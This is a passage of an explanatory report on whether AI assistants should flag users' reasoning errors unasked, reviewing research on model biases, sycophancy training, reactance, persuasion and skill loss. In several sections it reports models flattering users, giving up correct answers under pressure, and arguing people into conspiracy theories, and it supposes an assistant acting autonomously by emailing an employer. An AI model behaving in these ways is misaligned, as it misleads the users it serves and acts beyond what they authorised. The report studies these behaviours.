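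*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) gives the ecological approach some support. It found that adapting rationally to the statistics of realistic tasks is enough to account for much of human cognition. But a rule that suits most situations can still fail in a particular one, and Gigerenzer, who reported the lessons for gynaecologists, does not defend mistakes like the letter-writer's 90%. The dispute matters more for gambles and everyday choices, where the assistant can easily mistake an unstated reason for a bias.

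Tests of AI models often use the standards of one side in the dispute. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) covers nine biases and defines the unbiased answer by expected value or, where it applies, Bayes' rule. A developer who used such scores to train an assistant to correct people would teach it to treat departures from those standards as errors, including some that make sense for the user.

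### The models' own biases

The models that would correct users have biases too. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), anchoring shifted the results of all ten models by 7.6 to 66 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the shift was 45.5 points. The sunk cost effect was smaller, at 3.6 to 15 points in six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A model that shares a user's bias will probably miss the error, while one with the opposite bias may object to sound reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models for six biases. Anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, but four of the other five biases went in the opposite direction in every model. If a model overcompensates in the same way when it judges other people's arguments, it will correct users who reasoned well.

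Models can also copy people uncritically. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies of equal value, and said that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 units of the second. The models came to favour the first currency, even though preferring 12 units to 11 isn't evidence that people like that currency better. Both models also showed loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) after reading about people who showed it, even when the text described it as a bias.

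Attempts to remove models' biases have had weak results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility. This made the answers somewhat more rational, but adding more useful information to the instruction did not help. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking a model for several estimates does not consistently reduce bias.

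*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that debiasing prompts greatly reduced models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. But the prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement tasks that included base-rate neglect, anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, the biases an assistant would most often need to recognise. Adjusting the models' internal activity worked better, reducing the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. In one model, though, the adjustment for judgement biases lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points. Both this study and Bini and colleagues' used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

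### When training against sycophancy goes too far

Developers who want assistants to correct people more often may train them to resist users' opinions. If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can learn to disagree whether or not the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes guarding against this by including equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong.

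*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,000 cases in which a model answered a question incorrectly and a simulated user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of disagreement with mistaken users accepted only 27% to 47% of these valid corrections. The same kinds of model without that training accepted 61% to 75% when prompted to reason step by step. A training method that rewarded useful reasoning steps did about as well as the step-by-step prompt (65% to 80%) and also reduced sycophancy, so training can make models less sycophantic without making them less willing to accept valid corrections. All the models were small and considerably older than today's assistants.

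Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer because the user insists, from rational updating, where it drops a wrong answer because it has seen good evidence. They trained four small models to resist pressure and then tested both behaviours. On a set of fact-checking questions, one Llama model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but its rate of rational updating fell by 49 to 54 points. Three of the four models showed this kind of trade-off on three of the four sets of questions. Training for both goals at once reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

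Even before this training, the models updated less often when evidence came as the user's own claim than when the same evidence came as a reference note. This matters for the letter because only the user can supply the missing facts about symptoms. An assistant that has raised a false alarm needs to withdraw it when the user replies, "But I had symptoms."

Instructing a model not to be sycophantic can make it abandon correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such instructions. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, two models changed about 21% to 22% of their correct answers to expressions of uncertainty. This happened less often with reasoning switched on.

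These experiments measure false alarms only indirectly. A model that rejects a valid correction is defending its own wrong answer to a user's question. The letter-writer hasn't challenged the assistant or asked it about probability, and a model that sticks to its own answers may still leave other people's sound reasoning alone. Tests of models' own biases are also indirect, because judging someone else's argument is a different task from solving a puzzle, and models may have a bias blind spot, noticing bias in others' reasoning more easily than in their own.

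A direct test would use ordinary requests that contain sound reasoning and count how often the assistant objects. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, but their requests contain faulty premises rather than faulty inferences. Researchers would also have to ask users what they had left out of their requests, because a correction that seems right can be wrong once the missing facts are known.

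## How people take help they did not request

A correct remark helps only if the user takes it in. A user might be irritated by the note about false positives and still book a second test, or thank the assistant warmly and resign anyway. Liking a correction, accepting it and benefiting from it are therefore separate outcomes, and most experiments on unrequested help measure only the first two.

### Advice that pushes people the other way

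Reactance is the resistance people feel when something seems to restrict their freedom to decide. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, gave the example of a Mr Smith who often plays golf on Sundays. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play, and he suddenly wants to stay in his workshop.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) tested whether advice against an option can make people more likely to choose it. In the study, 130 students saw four granola bar recipes with ratings for taste and calories. Two of the recipes were clearly better than the others. The students then read a recommendation for or against one recipe, from either a health magazine or a stranger at a shopping mall. When the magazine recommended the tastier of the two good bars, 71% chose it. When the magazine recommended against that bar, 93% chose it. The stranger's advice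 made almost no difference, with about 60% choosing the bar either way.

Each group had only about 16 people, and there was no group without advice, so the size of the backlash is uncertain. But it appeared again in a second experiment with 90 students, where it depended on having a real choice. Of the students who thought they might receive the bar they picked, 95% chose the one the magazine had advised against, compared with 44% of those who expected a random bar. The students who had a real choice and defied the magazine found the decision harder and less satisfying, but they were also more confident that they had chosen correctly. Correcting someone who is about to leave a job could provoke a similar backlash.

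People also differ widely in how they react to unrequested advice. In a third experiment, Fitzsimons and Lehmann used a questionnaire to measure how readily students resent restrictions. When a magazine advised against a bar, 79% of the more resentful half chose it, compared with 36% of the other half. When the magazine recommended the bar, 53% of the more resentful half and 63% of the other half chose it. The same warning pushed some students towards the bar and others away from it. In a fourth experiment, about choosing a car, the more resentful half showed a similar backlash, but the warning had little effect on the others.

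The magazine gave a verdict on a matter of taste without giving a reason. "You shouldn't resign" would be advice of this kind. Telling a user that most positive results come from healthy people is not a recommendation, and the user can check it, so it may provoke less resistance. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that explaining the basis for a recommendation might help, but they did not test this and doubt it would always work.

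### Help as a sign of incompetence

Unrequested help can also hurt because of what it implies about the recipient. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied self-threat, which people experience when something challenges their view of themselves as good or successful. At work, that view depends heavily on being able to do the job well and without help. An unrequested offer of help may suggest that the helper thinks they can't.

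In their first experiment, Harari and Amir asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined seeing the message "Hey, let me help you with this" pop up. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and said how willing they would be to accept the help.

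The second experiment, with 571 workers, compared requested help with two kinds of unrequested help from an imaginary AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the AI offered to work on some ideas and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In the other, it had already made a draft presentation from the user's data.

| Situation | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
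| Experiment 1: colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Experiment 2: AI add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Experiment 2: AI add-on, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Experiment 2: AI add-on, acted unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help in both experiments. The difference was much larger for the colleague than for ChatGPT, mainly because people found ChatGPT more threatening than the colleague even when they had asked for help. Harari and Amir argue that help is easier to accept from colleagues because colleagues exchange favours, whereas people don't expect to return a favour to ChatGPT. After unrequested help, participants also thought they would be less likely to use the technology again and expected it to improve their performance less.

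Offering help was no less threatening than acting without permission, so having the assistant ask politely may not solve the problem. Perhaps the offer itself implies that the user can't cope, even if the user can decline it.

Self-threat explains only part of the reluctance. In the second experiment, willingness was 0.47 points lower for each extra point of threat. Offers raised threat by 0.46 points, which would account for about 0.22 of the 0.50-point drop in willingness. That share may be an overestimate, because participants reported threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, and people who disliked the help for some other reason may also have rated it as more threatening.

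Annoyance probably matters too. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who found unrequested AI tutoring annoying were less willing to accept it, and those who thought it would adapt to their needs were more willing. Concern about autonomy had no clear association with acceptance once the analysis accounted for these other opinions. People who feel that a tutor is taking over may report that feeling as annoyance.

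A flag on the resignation letter could be more or less threatening than Harari and Amir's messages. The pop-up interrupted someone working alone, whereas the letter-writer has asked an assistant for something and would be less surprised by a comment. But the pop-up only offered ideas for a presentation, while a flag points out a possible mistake, which reflects more directly on the user's competence.

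Research on advice between people suggests that it also matters whether someone privately wants advice. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* found that people thought unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to follow it, but that people who wanted advice responded to it better. A letter-writer who privately doubts the 90% might welcome the note. Someone who is certain of the 90% will probably welcome it less, even though they need it more.

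### Timing and control

People who have tried assistants that speak up unasked often object to the interruption more than to the help. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested a game assistant that commented after every move, and four of the ten players complained about it. One said it interrupted while he was still placing a piece of track. Several of these players liked the assistant's explanations when they asked for them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), one participant felt "pressure" when the assistant responded to a half-formed thought, while another was pleased to hear that they were on the right track.

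How a suggestion appears also matters. Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) found suggestions less intrusive when they appeared at the edge of the screen and faded away. All three studies are small and rely on participants' own reports, but they support putting a note after the letter, where it does not interrupt the user's writing or need a reply.

Accuracy also affects how people take unrequested help. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 software developers who used an assistant in their work for five days. Most found it easy to use, but only 27% thought its suggestions were reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One developer complained that it didn't understand the conventions of their kind of code. Some apparent resentment of unrequested help may therefore be a sensible response to false alarms.

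Asking for permission to help can annoy users. The 20 participants in *ProAgent* (2025) tried several systems that volunteer help in daily life, and found some less useful because those systems often asked whether the user needed help instead of giving the information.

How much an assistant does on its own also affects whether people accept its help. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 people considered 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism (roughly, steering people while leaving them the final say). They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, though they did not always think these actions reduced their autonomy. They may have worried instead about mistakes or who would be responsible for them.

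Harari and Amir found that acting was no worse than offering, which seems to conflict with this, but the AI add-on only produced a draft that the worker could ignore. An assistant that emailed the employer to postpone the resignation would be acting much more autonomously, and users would probably object to that much more than to having the error pointed out.

People may respond better to help they have chosen in advance. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Those who talked to an AI rated the conversation better if they had wanted an AI. For those who talked to a human, preference made no significant difference. If the same is true of corrections, users would welcome them more if they could turn them on in a setting, even if that setting also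 led to more false alarms.

### The tone of a correction

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine having a goal and a plan that conflicts with it. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat more healthily but now intends to have a large fast-food meal. This resembles a reasoning error because the plan conflicts with the person's own aims, though giving in to temptation isn't always a mistake in reasoning.

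A chatbot then responded in one of three styles. The direct version told the person what they should and should not do. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The hinting version seemed to reveal its opinion by accident before correcting itself, for example by calling the meal "less nutritious" and then suggesting a vegetable wrap.

On scales from 1 to 7, participants felt less angry with the polite chatbot than with the direct one (1.73 against 2.45) and felt less threat to their freedom (2.00 against 2.75). The polite chatbot also seemed more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62). The hinting chatbot produced about as much anger and sense of threat as the direct one, and its persuasiveness fell between the other two. It was more surprising than the polite chatbot, which some participants found boring. The surprise did not clearly help, since participants said all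 three styles made them stop and think to a similar degree.

This does not show that assistants should avoid stating errors plainly. Cox and colleagues' direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The experiment did not include a message that was direct without giving an order, such as "Your chance is nearer 9%." The polite chatbot also sometimes gave reasons, such as that a different meal might be healthier, and part of its advantage may have come from those reasons. The experiment asked people how persuasive a message felt, not what they understood from it. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that readers can miss a softened objection, so a polite correction may be pleasant to read but useless.

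### Do people prefer agreement or challenge?

Many people prefer an assistant that agrees with them when they can choose. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned their views, having been told to point out flaws and contradictions in reasoning. Participants did not know which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the one that affirmed their views.

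People who chose the sycophantic assistant often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a related three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the other two, and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Many of the conversations were about questionable plans, such as neglecting sleep, so agreement could have done harm.

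Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar without making people choose. They told one version of an assistant to put accuracy before agreement and to point out problems in the user's reasoning respectfully. Participants rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary version with no such instruction and two deliberately sycophantic ones. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. Yet in a separate test where a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. The results suggest that people dislike being challenged, but not that they want more flattery than they already get.

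Park, Varadarajan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). They measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser recommended family time because being there is a way of caring for the children. Another recommended it because turning down this job would leave the person free for a bigger offer. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help care for the children in the long run.

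Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the other decision, choosing it 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. This suggests users may be open to corrections, because a good correction of a reasoning error also starts from the user's own aims and reaches a different conclusion.

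But Park and colleagues inferred which decision each person would favour from a questionnaire about values. Some participants may have preferred the decision labelled as the opposite of theirs, in which case the third adviser was agreeing with them. The dilemmas were also not the participants' own. A clever counterargument is easier to enjoy when the decision is someone else's, which may explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' participants mostly chose agreement. Park and colleagues' participants also no longer preferred the third adviser when they picked advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when they only wanted advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them.

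*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. The most common request was for truthfulness, at 49%. The most common objection, raised by 18%, was to AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions. Some people wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", while others wanted the truth even if it hurts.

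An assistant could respect these wishes and still correct the letter-writer's 90%, as long as it doesn't comment on whether to resign. However, the people in the survey were describing an ideal assistant in about 40 words, and nobody had just told them they were wrong. It is easier to ask for the truth in general than to hear a particular truth that is unwelcome, so the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected are probably a better guide to how a correction feels.

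### Approval, acceptance and benefit

People can strongly approve of an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study's 572 participants included those who gave the advice.

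Participants found ChatGPT much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. This experiment provides little evidence about corrections, though, because the advisers hardly ever challenged anyone. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and never openly challenged it.

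AI can change people's minds when it disagrees with them, which helps them only if the AI is right. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%.

The table compares what the main studies measured.

| Study | Liking | Acceptance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzsimons and Lehmann | Satisfaction with the decision | Choice of product | Not measured |
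| Harari and Amir | Self-threat | Stated willingness | Not measured |
| Cox and colleagues | Anger and threat to freedom | How persuasive the message felt | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Choice of assistant and ratings | Stated intention to follow advice | Humility and social satisfaction, not quality of decisions |
| Park and colleagues | Choice of adviser | Not measured | Not measured |
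| Maier and colleagues | Ratings of the adviser | Donations | No correct answer to compare with |
| Naveed and Fain | Ratings of the assistant | Changes in opinion and writing | Quality of the final emails |

In one part of Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with different versions of an AI assistant. The more critical version changed their opinions no more often than the other versions, but it was more likely than the ordinary version to leave them less confident. In the other part, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version gave the feedback.

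People liked the critical assistant less, and their emails were no better. But complaining about headphones takes little reasoning, so there may have been few errors to correct. The participants had also agreed to get feedback, so the study tested criticism that people expected. The software developers and game players did get unrequested help with their own tasks, but the comments were about code and game moves. None of these studies tested whether people decide better when an assistant points out an error in their reasoning without being asked.

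This gap matters for the rule about when a doubtful correction is worth making. The threshold of 0.21 (for a benefit of 100, a false-alarm cost of 20 and an interruption cost of 5) assumed that every user acts on the remark. Suppose instead that only 21% do, the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's side. The benefit and the harm of a false alarm both shrink to 21% of their size, but everyone still has to read the note. The threshold then rises to

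(0.21 × 20 + 5) / (0.21 × (100 + 20)) ≈ 0.37

An assistant with a 23% chance of being right about the letter would now do better to stay silent. If a shorter note cut the burden of the interruption from 5 to 1, the threshold for speaking up would fall back to 21%. Brevity therefore matters most when few people are likely to listen. The rule still leaves out reactance, which could make some users hold on to the error more firmly than if the assistant had said nothing.

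## What people can do once the assistant is gone

A correction could help the letter-writer in three ways. It could give them a better answer now, so they replace 90% with 9% and hold off resigning. It could change their belief lastingly, so that two months later they still think they are probably healthy. Or it could improve how they reason without help, so that when their child gets a worrying result from a different test next year, they ask how common the disease is before they panic.

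Researchers have found much more evidence that conversations with AI improve people's answers and change their beliefs lastingly than evidence that these conversations help people reason better on their own. Dedicated training can improve unassisted reasoning for weeks or months, but trainees practise, and someone who reads a two-line note from an assistant may not.

### Beliefs that stay changed

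The best-known evidence of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory and responded to the evidence they had mentioned. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

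People who discussed their theory lowered their rating by 16.8 points more than the comparison group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. Costello and colleagues contacted these participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation. Assuming that everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their old belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

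People who had discussed one conspiracy theory also became slightly more doubtful about others, with their average belief in 15 widespread theories falling by about 3 points. This is the closest the experiments come to showing better reasoning, but the fall is less than a fifth of the effect on the theory people had discussed. It could also happen without people getting any better at weighing evidence, if they just became a little less suspicious of governments and companies.

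The exact figures are not fully reliable. In June 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers about problems with the data. The researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still find that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

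Other experiments had similar results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud took part in two experiments, and those who believed most strongly changed their minds most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that people believed the theories less and viewed Jews more favourably, and that both effects lasted. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes the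 latest experiments, which extend the method to newly emerging theories.

But a chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and told AI models to argue for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, and the arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative. If the conversations had made people better judges of evidence, the false arguments should have been clearly less persuasive.

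More encouragingly, arguments against the theory caused more of the large changes, a later correction could undo the harm, and models misled people much less when their instructions required accuracy. But these safeguards mostly depend on what the AI says rather than on people's ability to judge it. Similarly, the letter-writer could believe the 9% for years because an assistant said so, and would have believed 40% just as firmly.

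### Spotting fake news alone

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) tested whether such conversations teach people to judge new claims for themselves, and found no lasting gain in that skill.

Rani and colleagues analysed the results of 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants looked at four headlines with pictures, two real and two AI-generated, and judged whether each was real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a web search, tried to persuade people who were wrong and supported people who were right. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong. Finally, participants judged new items on their own.

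Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Because the chatbot always argued for the correct answer, this immediate gain shows only that people accepted what it told them.

When participants judged new items alone straight after these conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They became worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned to leave the checking to the chatbot.

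The judgements people made at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so people probably had not improved much after discussing eight items. It is less clear that the chatbot did them lasting harm. The larger drop at the end of the sessions may be partly due to tiredness after four long conversations. The study also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, and such a group might have become bored and careless too.

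Participants also wrote about what the chatbot had taught them and how they thought during the conversations. From these comments, Rani and colleagues classed eight people (12%) as "growing skeptics", who welcomed the chatbot's help at first but later said that it hadn't really taught them anything. The researchers suggest that designers could learn from this group, because they kept a critical distance from the AI and still benefited from it.

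Eight people's comments are weak evidence for this conclusion, and they show what those people thought of the chatbot, not how well they spotted fakes. The categories also overlap. Rani and colleagues use one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence. A larger group, 27%, came to trust the chatbot more and tended to say it had taught them to recognise false news, but the participants as a whole did not improve over the month. If people can't tell whether they are learning, user satisfaction surveys won't show whether corrections improve reasoning.

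### Giving up "I don't know"

Reasoning well without an assistant includes noticing when you don't know enough to answer. A letter-writer who isn't sure whether their tiredness last month counts as a symptom may do best to say "I can't tell yet" and call the clinic, rather than settle on 90% or 9%.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask an AI for advice. In a repeat of this experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

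In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically next to each question. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results. The share of wrong answers was calculated from the other two columns.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice displayed, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
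| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice displayed, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

In the last experiment, "I don't know" answers almost disappeared even though nobody had asked for advice. People who ask for advice have already decided that they want an answer, which would explain why they then give one, but that explanation doesn't apply here. An unasked correction also appears without a request, so it could lead users to settle a question they would have done better to leave open.

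The advice also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. If people had used it only where they knew nothing, they would have got as many questions right as the people without AI. In one experiment, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with access to AI and 30 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong on purpose by choosing details so minor that the model would probably invent an answer. They needed bad advice to separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a correct one, because people who stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is good are just using a good source. The drop in correct answers therefore doesn't measure how much harm ordinary AI advice does. Nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as completely when the AI is usually right. The participants also had no warning that this AI was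 unreliable, and it may have been reasonable for them to trust it if other AI tools had given them good answers.

Still, someone who receives a false alarm is in much the same position as these participants, who saw a fluent but mistaken remark from a source that is usually right. Money made participants more careful, and someone whose job is at stake has far more to lose than 10 cents. But even the participants who stood to lose money gave wrong answers 79% of the time when they saw the advice. If the assistant writes only "your chance is nearer 9%", the letter-writer may replace one unwarranted certainty with another. Adding "this depends on whether you had symptoms, so ask the clinic" gives them a reason to wait.

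People listen less to an assistant that keeps misleading them, but only if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the misleading ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the misleading assistants persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38% of the time.

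People trusted all the assistants from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A conversational tone may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which people put more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when the chatbots' information was badly wrong.

Users seldom find out whether a correction was right. The letter-writer may find out from a second test, but someone who drops a sound argument after a false alarm may never learn that it was sound. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. A short flag is closer to the bare statement, so it is probably less persuasive than a long discussion, whether the flag is right or wrong.

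### Answers and hints in school mathematics

The clearest evidence that AI help can weaken unassisted performance comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The experiment covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, according to an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

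One group of students practised with "GPT Base", a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, which gave answers when asked. Another used "GPT Tutor", which guided students with hints and drew on input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the publication of the business school involved. A third group had only their usual materials, such as the textbook. All the students later took an exam without AI.

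During practice, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the GPT Base group would average about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group would average about 68 in practice and close to 30 in the exam.

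The hints protected students' learning but don't seem to have added to it. An assistant could more than double people's performance while they use it, yet leave them about as capable as before. The experiment also can't show that hints alone made the difference, because GPT Tutor included teachers' input too.

The students who used GPT Base seem to have skipped the practice that would have taught them the material. In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says students tend to treat ordinary AI tools as "an answer machine". The students using GPT Base copied its answers even when the answers were flawed, and misjudged how much they had learned.

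AI explanations can also teach people. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with under 2% for those who had no help. Learning may depend on whether people still do some of the work themselves.

By that standard, an unasked correction has one advantage over GPT Base. It comes after the letter-writer has reached a conclusion, whereas the students could ask for an answer before trying the problem. This makes it more like a teacher's mark on finished homework. People in the early experiments on overconfidence also learned from feedback on their own mistakes, but they were about to make more estimates and could use the lesson. The letter-writer may accept the 9% and never think about base rates again.

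### The comparison with calculators

Perhaps none of this matters. Few adults can do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are reliable and always available. If an assistant will also catch the next misread test result, the letter-writer has little need to learn how.

The comparison would hold only if the assistant were nearly always right when it pointed out an error and rarely missed a serious one. It would also have to be present wherever people make decisions, and its users would still have to understand enough to give it the relevant facts.

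The reply is convincing about the arithmetic. Nobody needs to apply Bayes' rule by hand, any more than they need to do long division by hand. But someone who uses a calculator has to know which sum to enter. To get a reliable estimate, the letter-writer has to tell the assistant whether they had symptoms, and a person who doesn't see why the base rate matters may not think to mention them. A good assistant could ask, though it would then be doing more than a calculator does. Marcoccia and colleagues draw on a distinction between tools that support a mental task and tools that take it over. A calculator takes over the sum and leaves the user to decide what to work out. An assistant that corrects people unasked also takes over noticing that something needs working out.

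A calculator is also almost never wrong unless the user presses the wrong key, and someone who knows roughly how large the answer should be will usually notice that mistake. When users rarely make errors, half of an assistant's corrections can be wrong. Bastani and colleagues argue more generally that AI is fallible, so users must be able to check it. To recognise a bad correction, a person needs largely the same skill that depending on the assistant would weaken.

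Still, the assistant doesn't have to be perfect for people to end up making fewer errors overall. Let *s* be the share of their own reasoning errors that people catch if they have never depended on an assistant, and *d* the smaller share they catch alone once they do. Suppose the assistant sees a share *c* of their decisions and prevents a share *a* of the errors in them. If people catch the usual share *d* of whatever the assistant misses, the total share of errors they avoid is *d* + *ca*(1 − *d*). This is better than *s* if

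*ca* > (*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

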